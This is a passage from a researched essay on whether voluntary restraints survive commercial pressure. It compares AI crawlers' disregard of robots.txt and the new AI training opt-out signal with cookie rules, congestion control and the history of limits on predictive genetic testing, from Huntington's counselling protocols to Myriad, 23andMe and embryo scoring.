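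TollBit found that 30 percent of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt rules, with ChatGPT the worst offender, Digiday reported. For the first half of 2026, TollBit counted agents instead of requests, and about 15 percent of the page-fetching agents it identified in Europe had reached forbidden addresses, according to PPC Land (2026). Because one figure is a share of requests and the other a share of agents, they don't show that behaviour improved.

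In the Duke experiment, OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, always obeyed a full ban in robots.txt. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the fetcher was reaching sites that had disallowed it. It also reports that OpenAI's documentation openly explained that robots.txt might not stop the fetcher because a person had asked for the page.

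That argument has some force. Koster's file was meant for robots that crawl on their own, and nobody expects an ordinary browser to consult it. But a publisher is no better off if a chatbot read its article a second ago rather than last year, and is arguably worse off, since the answer competes directly with today's page. OpenAI kept the rule for training but bypassed it when fetching pages to answer users, a growing use that publishers also wanted to control.

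Perplexity ignored bans on its crawler less openly. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts how Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, documented in August 2025 that Perplexity was using other identities and changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler. Publishers would have had trouble spotting these visits in their logs.

### A new signal from four companies

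Nearly two years ago the IETF began work on new standards that build partly on robots.txt. Its AI Preferences group wants to let websites state how others may use their content, as well as whether crawlers may fetch it. The existing standard covers only crawling, as Google pointed out in a video covered in *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026). The group has nearly agreed on what "AI training" means and has provisionally defined "search", but it is still arguing about the use of pages to answer questions.

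On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a signal that lets a site refuse AI training by every participating company with a few lines in robots.txt. Kelley, an Anthropic employee, proposed it in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Until now, site owners have had to name each crawler and keep adding new ones.

The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and more than 1,000 arrive each year. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks it might become the standard in practice anyway, because the largest search and AI companies have all committed to adopting it by 2027. She also notes that it has no equivalent setting for search, although the two companies that run almost the entire search market support the proposal and could have made it easy to allow search while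 refusing AI training.

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the opt-out signal as voluntary and limited to training. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Google will also apply the signal to pages that its Gemini models consult when answering. Microsoft will stop honouring its older opt-outs on March 1, 2027, so sites that relied on them must switch to the new signal or lose their protection.

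Courtesy is only part of the companies' motive. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, who include most of the largest American and European developers, have committed to obeying machine-readable preferences. Someone therefore had to define the format of those preferences, and the four companies chose one that does not address search.

Some people would prefer the IETF to do less. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) defends automated access in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* because people use crawlers to find, preserve and study information. Blunt rules already block some of these uses. Zyte, a company that sells web scraping, found in its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7 percent of sites banned AI crawlers by name and another 27.2 percent banned all bots, including those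 used by archives and researchers.

Website owners are turning to companies that can block crawlers. Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers since July 2025, and in September 2025 it managed the robots.txt files of more than 3.8 million domains. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that Cloudflare's version of robots.txt has separate settings for search, AI answers and training.

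### Why the rules fared differently

| | Congestion control | Refusing third-party cookies | robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts it into practice | A few makers of operating systems and large server operators | A few browser makers | Anyone who writes a crawler |
| Who is hurt by a breach | Everyone on the crowded link, sometimes including the sender | Readers, who rarely notice | Site owners, who may see it in their logs |
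| What a breach earns | Speed | Targeted advertising | Text for training and for answers |

Default settings protected congestion control but defeated the cookie rule, because their effect depends on how cautious the company setting them is. Having only a few companies involved can likewise help or hurt a precaution. The two companies that made nearly all browsers could have agreed to put the cookie rule on almost every computer in the world, but both declined in 1997. Crawler operators cannot all make such an agreement, and the four companies behind the new signal cannot commit a scraper that hides its name to following it.

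Revenue explains more. Apple's Safari and Google's Chrome face the same technical choice about the same cookies, but Apple, which earns most of its money from devices, blocks them and Google does not. The comparison is imperfect because Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, both receive large payments from Google for making its search engine the default. But search advertisements depend mainly on what a person has just typed, so both companies can block trackers without endangering that income. Whether a company follows a rule seems to depend on whether its income relies on the particular thing the rule forbids.

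Commercial interests conflict little, if at all, with congestion control. YouTube would like a larger share of a crowded link, and Google's congestion control algorithm, BBR, sometimes gets it one, but a congestion collapse would stop YouTube's videos along with everyone else's. Advertising networks don't suffer a similar harm when readers lose their privacy.

Kristol's complaint about delay suggests another explanation: a rule lasts if it is in the software before anyone makes money by breaking it. Congestion control was in place years before the network opened to business, while the cookie rule arrived just too late. Later events fit this explanation less well. The robots.txt convention was nearly 30 years old when AI companies began collecting text for chatbots, yet Perplexity and ByteDance did not follow it. Apple began blocking third-party cookies when advertising networks were already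 well established, and has become stricter since.

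## Did geneticists' limits on predictive testing hold in the clinic?

A laboratory can refuse to run a test, whereas a website owner can only ask a crawler to stay away. Geneticists relied on that power when they learned to predict disease in healthy people. *Framing utility* (Sturdy, 2022) traces their caution to earlier geneticists' support for eugenics, the attempt to control who had children. In 1975 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised that genetic screening should be voluntary and that qualified counsellors should be available, so that the people taking the test would decide what to do about the result.

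### Huntington's disease

Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 60. From 1986 a few centres could estimate whether a healthy person had inherited the disease by comparing DNA from several relatives. After researchers identified the gene in 1993, they could test the person directly.

Doctors had no way to prevent Huntington's disease or slow it down, so a positive result gave people years of warning but few medical options. Researchers feared that some would kill themselves. Of 452 deceased people with the disease, 5.7 percent had died by suicide, according to *Suicide and attempted suicide in Huntington disease* (1986).

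Patients' associations and neurologists agreed in 1985, before any centre offered the test, to write rules for it. They adopted the first version in 1989 and revised it after the discovery of the gene. *Guidelines for the molecular genetics predictive test in Huntington's disease* (1994) set these conditions, among others:

- Only adults could take the test, and only by their own choice. Centres were to ignore requests from relatives, employers or insurers.
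- At least a month had to pass between the first counselling and the decision to take the test.
- A counsellor had to give the result in person, never by telephone or post, and people could change their minds about hearing it.
- The counsellor had to contact them again within a week, whatever the result.

The laboratory was to withhold the result even from the counsellors until shortly before the appointment, so that knowing it could not influence what they said. Counsellors were also to tell couples that there was no valid reason to test a fetus if they meant to continue the pregnancy whatever the result, since the child would then grow up with a result it had not asked for.

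These rules had no legal force, but some laboratories enforced them. The University of Pittsburgh's *Presymptomatic Testing for Huntington Disease* tells doctors that the university's laboratory will not begin a predictive test until a certified genetic counsellor or medical geneticist has signed the consent form. Doctors therefore cannot skip the counselling unless they use another laboratory.

An international group led by European specialists later reviewed the rules in *Recommendations for the predictive genetic test in Huntington's disease* (MacLeod, Tibben and colleagues, 2012). The group called them "not intended as rigid rules" and gave reasons for the main changes. They relaxed the advice on testing in pregnancy and let people in remote areas hear their result from a local clinician, but kept the month's wait. They replaced "adult" with a minimum age of 18 because people in some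 countries could make their own medical decisions from as young as 14. However, they advised clinics to counsel teenagers who asked for the test instead of simply turning them away.

This is a clear case of revising a restraint, since the reviewers collected the evidence first and changed only the parts it affected. The age limit is the weakest part. The reviewers kept it as a precaution because they had no reliable evidence on whether testing helps or harms minors, but the limit also keeps that evidence scarce. Fredrickson had complained that the recombinant DNA rules had the same effect.

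### What happened to the people who took the test

Most people at risk of Huntington's disease do not take the predictive test. In *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) reported that 23 British centres carried out 9,407 tests between 1993 and 2014. They estimated that 17.4 percent of those at risk had been tested, assuming 4.2 people at 50 percent risk for every patient with symptoms and adding those who came of age or learned of their risk over the period. A similar calculation for the Australian state of Victoria gave 15.4 percent.

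*Ethics in genetic counselling* explains that many people prefer to keep hoping they are unaffected. But Baig and colleagues also mention the cost of travel, missed work and the inflexibility of the process, so the protocol probably discouraged some people who did want to know.

Predictive testing did not lead to the feared wave of suicides. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide* collected reports from testing centres on 4,527 people who had received results. Five had killed themselves, 21 had attempted suicide and 18 had been hospitalized for psychiatric reasons. These 44 people were just under 1 percent of the total. All five who died already had signs of the disease, but bad news still mattered. Of the 13 people without symptoms who had such a crisis in the first year, 11 had learned that their risk was higher.

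Huntington's itself raises the risk of suicide, so some of the crises after testing would have happened anyway. Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022) found in *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington's disease* that people in England with the disease had about nine times the odds of dying by suicide as people without it.

The survey cannot show whether the protocol was necessary. Its participants had chosen to take the test, which most people at risk of the disease do not do, and they had generally received counselling. The counselling may have prevented suicides, or few people willing to take the test may ever have been at risk of suicide.

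Clinics do not always follow the protocol well. In *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025), a person whose mother had the disease describes having one counselling session before the test and another for the result, with no offer of further counselling and out-of-date information about symptoms. One account cannot show how common this is. The same review still describes a series of counselling sessions as the norm more than 30 years after the first guidelines, so the restraint has been kept, with some revision.

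### Why companies had little to gain

At least one company wanted to sell the test. In 1986 Integrated Genetics, a Massachusetts firm, had a federal grant to develop a Huntington's test and to become the central laboratory for many institutions. Its plan included evaluating counselling procedures, so it was working within the researchers' approach.

However, the market for predictive Huntington's tests was tiny. British centres carry out about 20 a year for every million people. At that rate, a country of 300 million would carry out 6,000 a year, which would bring in about $14 million at $2,400 each, the price Myriad Genetics first charged for its breast cancer test. Myriad's test brought in more than $400 million in 2011. People need the Huntington's test only once, and there has been no drug to sell to those who test positive.

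The Huntington's protocol is therefore weak evidence that caution survives commerce, because companies gave up little by respecting it. That could change soon. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the FDA will decide by May 1, 2027, whether to approve the first treatment designed to slow the disease. The evidence for it is hopeful but complicated, according to HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*. If a treatment proves to work best before symptoms appear, people at risk will have more reason to take the test early, and the treatment's maker will have a financial reason to encourage them. Clinics might then shorten the wait because of the evidence, the money or both.

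### Cystic fibrosis: waiting for the pilots

Cystic fibrosis damages the lungs and digestion. Children develop it only if they inherit a faulty copy of the same gene from both parents, who are usually healthy carriers with one faulty copy each. Each child of two carriers has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. About 1 in 25 to 30 people of northern European descent is a carrier.

In September 1989, researchers announced that they had found the cystic fibrosis gene and a mutation present in about 70 percent of carriers. Laboratories could now look for carriers with no family history of the disease, and some geneticists wanted to screen the whole population. Two months later, the American Society of Human Genetics advised waiting until the test could find more carriers and people knew more about the effects of screening.

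A calculation shows why the society hesitated. If 100,000 couples take the test and 1 person in 25 is a carrier, both partners are carriers in 160 couples.

| | Test finds 70% of carriers | Test finds 90% of carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier couples in which both partners test positive | 78 | 130 |
| Carrier couples in which only one tests positive | 67 | 29 |
| Carrier couples in which neither tests positive | 14 | 2 |
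| All couples in which only one partner tests positive | 5,443 | 6,941 |
| Chance of an affected child for those couples, per pregnancy | 1 in 324 | 1 in 964 |

The 1989 test would have missed at least one partner in half of the couples in which both were carriers. More than 5,000 couples would also have learned that their risk was raised, but not whether the second partner was a carrier. A journalist called this "genetic limbo". There were far too few counsellors to explain such results to everyone.

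By 1992 laboratories could detect nearly 90 percent of carriers. As the table shows, the higher detection rate lowered the risk for couples in which only one partner tested positive, but it increased the number of such couples. The society again advised against testing people with no family history until pilot studies were complete. The American Medical Association and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists agreed, and population screening stayed on hold.

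In the pilots, demand depended on when and how the test was offered. Few adults responded to a letter, more accepted when staff offered the test on the spot, and most pregnant women took it. Carriers were often anxious at first, but for most the anxiety faded after counselling or a partner's negative test.

In 1997 a conference convened by the National Institutes of Health recommended offering the test to couples expecting or planning a child, people with a family history, and the partners of patients. The obstetricians' and geneticists' societies issued guidelines in 2001, and screening became routine in American prenatal care. At first doctors were to offer it mainly to ethnic groups at higher risk. *Changing trends in carrier screening for genetic disease in the United States* reports that by 2011 the obstetricians' society considered it reasonable to offer the test to all couples planning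 a pregnancy, partly because it had become hard to assign patients to distinct ethnic groups.

This restraint lasted about 12 years and ended with a revision of the advice. Geneticists had stated their conditions in advance, and the test improved and pilots took place before the change. Companies had far more potential sales than with Huntington's disease, since they could sell a test for every pregnancy. But they needed doctors to order it, and the doctors' societies had advised against it. Doctors also had reason to wait to protect themselves, because a couple with an affected child might sue if the test had failed to identify one parent as a carrier.

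Caution also meant that some couples had children with cystic fibrosis during those years without the warning they would have wanted. Evidence may not fully explain the American change of policy. Doctors in other countries could read the same studies, yet most countries have not introduced such screening into routine care, according to *Direct-to-consumer carrier screening for cystic fibrosis via a hospital website*.

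### Two ways to sell a breast cancer test

In August 1994 Mark Skolnick of Myriad Genetics, a company founded by University of Utah scientists, announced that his team had found BRCA1. Harmful mutations in this gene greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Researchers identified a second such gene, BRCA2, the following year.

Early estimates of carriers' cancer risk came from families in which many women had cancer, so they probably overstated the risk for other carriers. Nobody knew whether surgery or drugs would protect carriers. *When research seems like clinical care* reports that professional societies and patients' groups therefore wanted laboratories to offer the test only within research studies. Frances Visco of the National Breast Cancer Coalition, a patients' organization, told doctors in 1996 that testing outside good research was "harmful to your patients".

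Two companies began selling BRCA tests that year. Baldwin and Cook-Deegan (2013), in *Constructing narratives of heroism and villainy*, compare their terms:

| | OncorMed | Myriad |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Research studies approved by ethics boards | Ordinary medical practice |
| Eligibility | Strict requirements for family history | Guidelines, with no refusals for unsuitable patients |
| Counselling | Required before and after the test | No check that it had happened or was available |
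| Consent | Required | No signed copy required |

Skolnick defended Myriad's approach in the same journal issue as Visco's appeal. He thought it unethical to withhold knowledge from women who wanted it, and said elsewhere that a DNA test was no different from a test for blood fats. *Commercial Opportunities and Ethical Pitfalls in Personalized Medicine* recounts that Myriad had given away thousands of tests to attract attention before it launched its product in November 1996.

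The limit eroded even though nothing researchers had learned by November 1996 answered the doubts behind it. Myriad had never promised to keep the limit, and OncorMed, which had, did not survive as a business. The two companies sued each other, and the settlement gave Myriad the patent rights. Baldwin and Cook-Deegan attribute Myriad's success mainly to its patents, so OncorMed's failure does not show that customers rejected it for being careful.

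### The Task Force of 1997

Genentech, which was developing the breast cancer drug Herceptin in the same years, had to prove to the FDA that the drug was safe and effective before selling it. Myriad did not have to do the same for its test, because the FDA applied its rules on medical tests to kits but not to services, in which a laboratory receives a blood sample and returns a result. Federal law required such laboratories to measure accurately, but not to show that patients benefited from knowing the result.

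Geneticists tried to close this gap. In 1995 the Task Force on Genetic Testing, set up by a federal working group on the ethics of genome research, began studying it. In a January 1997 draft, the Task Force proposed that every organization developing a new predictive test should submit evidence for outside review, whether it planned to sell the test as a kit or a service. Some members dissented, and in its final report that autumn the Task Force asked organizations to "comply voluntarily". BioCentury's *Genetic Testing* (1997) reported to the industry that the Task Force had softened its position on oversight.

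The Task Force got the federal advisory committee it had requested. In 2000 that committee went further and recommended that the FDA review all new genetic tests before anyone sold them. The FDA did not take on that job. It finally issued a rule covering laboratory services in 2024, but a federal court struck it down within a year. The main lasting result was the concept of "clinical utility", meaning evidence that a test benefits the person who takes it. Sturdy notes that the concept spread widely among professional guideline writers and the bodies that judge whether new genetic tests are worth introducing, even though companies could start selling tests without such evidence.

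### Advertisements and patents

Myriad also advertised to the public in Atlanta and Denver in 2002, urging women with a family history of cancer to ask their doctors about the test. At one Denver health plan, referrals to genetic services more than doubled, and a smaller share of the women referred had a high chance of carrying a mutation. These women still needed a doctor to order the test, unlike the customers of companies that later sold genetic tests directly.

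Meanwhile Myriad used its patents to remove competitors. In 1998 it wrote to University of Pennsylvania researchers who tested women for BRCA mutations, and after increasingly aggressive letters the researchers stopped testing. Nine laboratories left the market, according to *After Myriad*, and Myriad became the only commercial provider in the United States. It made similar demands of Ontario in 2001, but the province's public health system kept running most of its own tests, and Myriad never sued.

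Myriad's monopoly let it set the conditions for testing. The editors of *Physical Review* had used a similar position in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. Myriad could have required counselling for every patient in the country without losing any to a rival, but it used its monopoly to protect its sales. By 2012 its standard test had a list price of about $3,300, although the cost of sequencing DNA had fallen dramatically.

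In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that isolating a natural gene was not enough to make it patentable. Rival laboratories announced BRCA tests within days, some much cheaper. The ruling ended the monopoly but did not restore the limits of 1996, because the new laboratories did not have to keep testing within research either.

### Did early BRCA testing harm women?

Myriad's critics had good reason to fear that doctors would misread the results. In 1997 Francis Giardiello and colleagues studied patients who had taken a commercial test for an inherited form of colon cancer. Fewer than one in five had received genetic counselling beforehand, and nearly a third of their doctors would have misinterpreted the result. The test was for a different gene, but doctors could make the same mistakes under Myriad's terms.

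The test also gave false reassurance. From 2002 Myriad's standard test looked for only five specific large rearrangements, in which long stretches of a gene are missing or duplicated. In 2006 the geneticist Mary-Claire King and her colleagues published a study of 300 families with at least four cases of breast or ovarian cancer whose commercial BRCA tests had been negative. About 12 percent carried a rearrangement that the test had missed. Later that year Myriad began selling an additional, comprehensive test for large rearrangements for about $700. Other laboratories might have offered such a test sooner if Myriad's patents had not shut them out.

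Many carriers did benefit from the information, as Skolnick had expected. Studies published in 2002 showed that removing the ovaries greatly reduced the risk of cancer in women with BRCA mutations. If 30 percent of women with a BRCA1 mutation develop ovarian cancer between the ages of 40 and 70, a figure within the published range, their risk averages about 1 percent a year. At that rate, about five of every 100 such women who were 40 at Myriad's launch would have developed the disease before the 2002 results, and surgery would have prevented most of those cases.

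This calculation overstates the harm of caution, because some of these women could still have been tested under OncorMed's approach. Those with strong family histories, who were the most likely to carry a mutation, could have taken the test in a study. Women who lived far from a research centre or did not meet the criteria would have missed out. Some women also had irreversible surgery before anyone had shown that it worked. Most carriers among them probably benefited, but their doctors could not properly explain the risk they were taking.

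Early testing probably helped more women than it harmed. This judgement covers only carriers who received accurate results, because nobody surveyed Myriad's early customers as researchers had surveyed the 4,527 people who took the Huntington's test. The studies that found little lasting distress after BRCA results mostly followed women who had received counselling. The requirements that came with research testing, particularly counselling, were therefore more worth keeping than the restriction to research itself. Counselling would have cost Myriad some sales but delayed few women for long.

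Limiting tests to research studies would also have made it easier to share the results. Myriad's wider testing could have had an advantage, because testing more women produces more data on which mutations are dangerous. But in late 2004 the company stopped sending its findings to the public database that doctors used to interpret rare mutations. By 2006, withholding them was a deliberate strategy to keep a commercial advantage after its patents expired.

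## What changed when companies sold genetic tests directly to the public?

Myriad's customers needed a doctor's order, but from November 2007 anyone could buy a $999 test online from 23andMe, a Californian company. Anne Wojcicki and two partners had founded it the year before, and Google was an early investor. Customers spat into a tube, posted it and read their results on a website. The company skipped the clinics' counselling sessions, waiting periods and face-to-face results, and it let parents send in their children's saliva.

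### What a consumer test reads

A consumer test reads only a sample of the genome. A laboratory washes the customer's DNA over a chip covered in short DNA probes, and a fluorescent label shows which version of each variant the person has. According to FDAnews' *FDA Grants Marketing Approval for First Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Tests*, 23andMe's chip checks more than 500,000 variants. The whole genome has about 3 billion letters. Most of the variants checked are common, and researchers had linked some to diseases by comparing sick people with healthy ones. A common variant usually changes a person's risk only slightly.

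Suppose that 1 percent of people get a disease, 30 percent carry a certain variant, and carriers have 1.3 times the risk of non-carriers. If *r* is the risk for non-carriers, then 0.3 × 1.3*r* + 0.7*r* = 1 percent, so *r* is 0.92 percent and the carriers' risk is 1.19 percent. A company could truthfully tell a carrier that her risk was 30 percent higher than a non-carrier's. But about 12 in every 1,000 carriers would get the disease, compared with 9 in every 1,000 non-carriers, and 64 percent of patients would not carry the variant.

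Combining several variants into one estimate helped, but companies chose different variants and assumed different average risks. In 2009 Pauline Ng, Craig Venter and colleagues sent five people's DNA to 23andMe and a competitor, Navigenics. The companies' DNA readings matched more than 99 percent of the time, but for seven diseases, half or fewer of their risk predictions agreed. A year later, government investigators sent samples to four companies. Different companies told one man that his risk of prostate cancer was below average, average or above average.

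A few variants matter much more. One version of the APOE gene roughly triples the risk of Alzheimer's disease in people with a single copy, and BRCA mutations also have large effects. Consumer tests were therefore most informative about the diseases for which geneticists most wanted counselling.

### Objections and a warning letter

The American College of Medical Genetics had objected in 2004, before 23andMe existed. It wanted only qualified health professionals to provide genetic tests and called ordering them over the internet potentially harmful. The American Society of Human Genetics asked for less in 2007, wanting companies to disclose the evidence behind their tests and the government to make sure that laboratories did good work. Neither society had any power over a company that sold to the public.

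The FDA regulates tests that people use to diagnose or prevent disease, so it began discussing 23andMe's service with the company in July 2009. In 2012 the company applied for clearance of some of its reports. By then the price of the service had fallen to $99.

On November 22, 2013, the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its genetic testing service. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) describes more than 14 meetings and hundreds of emails with the company. Officials wrote that 23andMe had been selling the test for more than five years without finishing the studies needed to show that it worked. The company had not contacted the FDA since May, but it had started advertising on television and was offering reports on 254 diseases and conditions. The officials worried most that BRCA results might lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery or ignore a real risk, and that customers might change their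 doses of drugs such as the blood thinner warfarin.

23andMe (2013) admitted that it had not met the FDA's expectations on timing and communication. It stopped selling health reports in the United States but continued to sell ancestry reports. By then it was the last substantial company in the business, according to Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013). The company had also found another source of income in its customers' data. UNC School of Law's *23andMe gets FDA Approval to Market Genetic Test for Bloom’s Syndrome* reports that 23andMe signed deals giving the drug companies Pfizer and Genentech access to its research.

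The FDA then let the health reports back in stages:

| Date | What the FDA authorized |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | A test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disease |
| April 2017 | Risk reports for ten conditions, including Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's disease |
| March 2018 | A report on three BRCA mutations |
| January 2019 | A report on a hereditary colorectal cancer syndrome |
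| January 2022 | A report on a form of hereditary prostate cancer |

After authorizing the Bloom syndrome test, the FDA said it would exempt similar carrier tests from advance review, according to ESMO's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Direct to Consumer Genetic Carrier Test*. The FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests* explains that a company needs clearance for its first health-risk test but can add most later ones without review.

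To get the 2017 authorization, 23andMe had to show that the test read the variants accurately and that ordinary people understood the reports. People in its study understood more than 90 percent of the information. Like Huntington's patients, customers had the right not to know, because they had to choose separately whether to see results for diseases such as Alzheimer's, but they no longer had to talk to anyone first.

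By the definitions used here, 23andMe bypassed the geneticists' limit in 2007, because it did not need the doctors and clinics that followed that limit. The FDA later made part of the geneticists' caution binding but dropped the requirement to involve a professional. The FDA had evidence to support that decision, though 23andMe had produced the evidence on whether people understood their results.

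The remaining weakness was that the tests could falsely reassure customers. G2 Intelligence's *FDA Authorizes First Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Test for Cancer Risk* (2018) notes that the BRCA report covers three of more than 1,000 known mutations. About 2 percent of Ashkenazi Jewish women carry one of the three, but very few other women do, so most customers learn almost nothing from a negative result.

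### Did customers panic, or change their habits?

Geneticists had feared that people who learned their risks without support would suffer, while 23andMe promoted its service as a "first step in prevention". Researchers tested both ideas.

Cinnamon Bloss, Nicholas Schork and Eric Topol enrolled 3,639 people who bought a Navigenics scan at a discount. On average, the 2,037 who completed the follow-up about six months later were no more anxious than before, and their fat intake and exercise had not changed. Roughly 90 percent reported no distress about the test. The study had no comparison group, and the 44 percent who dropped out may have included some of the most upset.

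In 2009, Robert Green and colleagues published a stronger study, involving a more frightening genetic result. They recruited 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease and randomly chose which of them to tell about their version of APOE. The two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress over the following year. Among those told, people with the high-risk version were more distressed about the test than people without it. However, all the volunteers had received counselling, and the researchers had excluded people with serious anxiety or depression, so the trial is weaker evidence about people who read their results alone at home.

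23andMe's own researchers interviewed 32 customers who had learned from the company's website that they carried a BRCA mutation. None reported extreme anxiety, and several had relatives who got tested and turned out to be carriers too. The company stood to benefit from this finding, and customers who were angry or distressed may have been less willing to be interviewed.

The evidence against the company's promise of prevention is better. In 2016 Gareth Hollands and colleagues combined 18 controlled trials in which researchers told some people their genetic risk of a disease. Knowing their risk did not make people significantly more likely to stop smoking, eat better or exercise. On average, the tests seem to have done much less harm than geneticists had feared and less good than the company had advertised. A few people could still have done something drastic because of a wrong result.

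### False alarms in the raw data

The FDA reviewed 23andMe's reports, but customers could also download the rest of their data, and other websites offered to search it for disease mutations. The testing chips read common variants very accurately and rare ones badly, because the software identifies a carrier's signal by comparing many people. If only one person in 100,000 carries a mutation, the software has almost no carriers to compare, and a slight fault in the signal can make a noncarrier look like a carrier.

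In 2021, Michael Weedon and colleagues compared chip results with full sequencing in nearly 50,000 British volunteers. When a chip indicated a rare harmful BRCA mutation, the person had it only 4.2 percent of the time. The chips also missed about two thirds of the real mutations. These were research chips, but consumer companies use the same technology.

In 2018 Stephany Tandy-Connor and colleagues at Ambry Genetics, a clinical laboratory, retested variants reported in the raw data from 49 patients' consumer tests. Forty percent of the variants were false positives. Ambry had a financial interest in this result because it sells confirmatory tests, but Weedon's group had no such interest and found worse results. The FDA's fear that a woman might have needless surgery was therefore reasonable for raw data, if neither she nor her surgeon asked for a second test.

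### The data breach

In 2023 a hacker used passwords stolen from other websites to log in to about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe. The company had a feature that showed customers their genetic relatives, so each of these accounts gave access to information about roughly 490 other people. *23andMe to Pay $70 Million In Victim and State Settlements* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the number of customers affected at 6.9 million. The hacker offered lists of Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese customers for sale.

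The intrusion at 23andMe lasted about five months. The company began investigating only when the thief put the data up for sale and demanded a ransom, according to the Californian complaint described in *California sues 23andMe over alleged ‘lax’ data security* (Ding, 2026). Some of the passwords came from a 2017 breach at MyHeritage, a former partner, and 23andMe did not ask its customers to change their passwords after that breach.

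State investigators found that 23andMe had not required a second login step, checked passwords against lists of stolen ones, or properly investigated a massive spike in login attempts. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026) adds that the company then blamed its customers.

Security precautions such as a second login step would have been inexpensive, but the extra step annoys customers, and until the breach 23andMe bore little of the harm from weak security.

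### Who got the DNA?

Most 23andMe customers needed only one test, and *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe* (Ruwitch, 2025) describes the company's struggle to attract repeat customers as the central problem with its business. When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, the DNA data of 15 million people was a valuable asset for its creditors. About 80 percent of those people had agreed to let researchers use their data, but they had not chosen who would own it next.

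The drug company Regeneron won an auction in May with a bid of $256 million and promised to honour 23andMe's privacy policies. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that genetic data was not ordinary property. The court reopened the bidding, and TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that Wojcicki had set up to bid, won with $305 million. Judge Brian Walsh called the sale of genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers had not banned it.

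California argued that its genetic privacy law required 23andMe to ask each customer's permission before the sale. White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update* reports that courts refused to delay the deal, which closed in July 2025. The Record's *23andMe leadership grilled by lawmakers demanding answers about data security* reported that 1.9 million customers had chosen to delete their data by June. That was about one in eight, so most customers' data passed to the new owner without their doing anything.

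The states opposed the sale and won conditions. The institute, now called 23andMe Research Institute, agreed to stronger security, an advisory board and customers' right to delete their data. It also agreed to follow comprehensive privacy laws, including the many that exempt nonprofits. The states' opposition thus made 23andMe's voluntary privacy promises binding on its successor.

Penalties for the breach were less impressive. The bankruptcy court allowed the states' claims at $150 million, but the states recovered only $18 million, or 12%, because there was so little money, according to Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Multistate Settlement with 23andMe Over Genetic Data Breach* (2026). Customers who sued won a settlement of $46.75 million. 23andMe no longer had a business by October 2026, when California agreed to accept about $6 million, pending court approval, as California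 Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026) announced.

### Tests made in a single laboratory

The FDA could stop 23andMe but had not stopped Myriad, which sold a laboratory-developed test. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA’s Attempt to Regulate Lab-Developed Tests Struck Down in Federal Court* describes these as tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA maintained that such tests were medical devices but for decades chose not to enforce its rules on them, a policy it called "enforcement discretion". It did not extend this policy to tests sold directly to consumers.

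Whether the FDA reviewed a test therefore depended on whether a doctor ordered it, and companies could supply the doctor. In 2015 a start-up called Color began selling a $249 test of BRCA and other cancer genes over the internet. Customers who did not want to ask their own doctor could have a doctor who worked with Color order it. This arrangement probably screened out some unsuitable customers, but it fell well short of the counselling that geneticists had in mind in the 1990s.

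On May 6, 2024, the FDA issued a rule to end its leniency over four years. The American Clinical Laboratory Association, which represents laboratory companies, sued. So did the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society that includes many academic and hospital scientists. The society called the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab", according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*. Hospital laboratories make tests for rare diseases that no manufacturer would bother to sell, and they feared they could not afford the FDA's review. Academics joined industry in opposing regulation, as they had with the recombinant DNA bills of 1977.

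On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan struck down the whole rule. He relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies (Ropes & Gray, *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule*, 2025). He concluded that Congress had given the FDA power over devices but not over laboratories' testing services. The FDA did not appeal, and it withdrew the rule in September 2025. A company that mails out saliva kits and sells results to consumers probably still needs the FDA's permission, since a kit is a product. But the 1997 Task Force had hoped that somebody outside the laboratory would review every new predictive test, and that is now less likely unless Congress acts.

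### Adding up an embryo's genes

Embryo scoring companies work in this gap. During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. IVF clinics have long tested a few cells from embryos for abnormal chromosomes or single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Since 2019, companies have also ranked embryos by polygenic scores, which estimate the combined effect of many genetic variants.

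To calculate a score, a company counts how many copies of each variant an embryo has (none, one or two), multiplies the count by the variant's estimated effect, and adds up the results for thousands of variants or more. If one variant adds 0.3 points per copy and another subtracts 0.2, an embryo with two copies of the first and one of the second scores 0.4. The estimated effects come from studies of adults.

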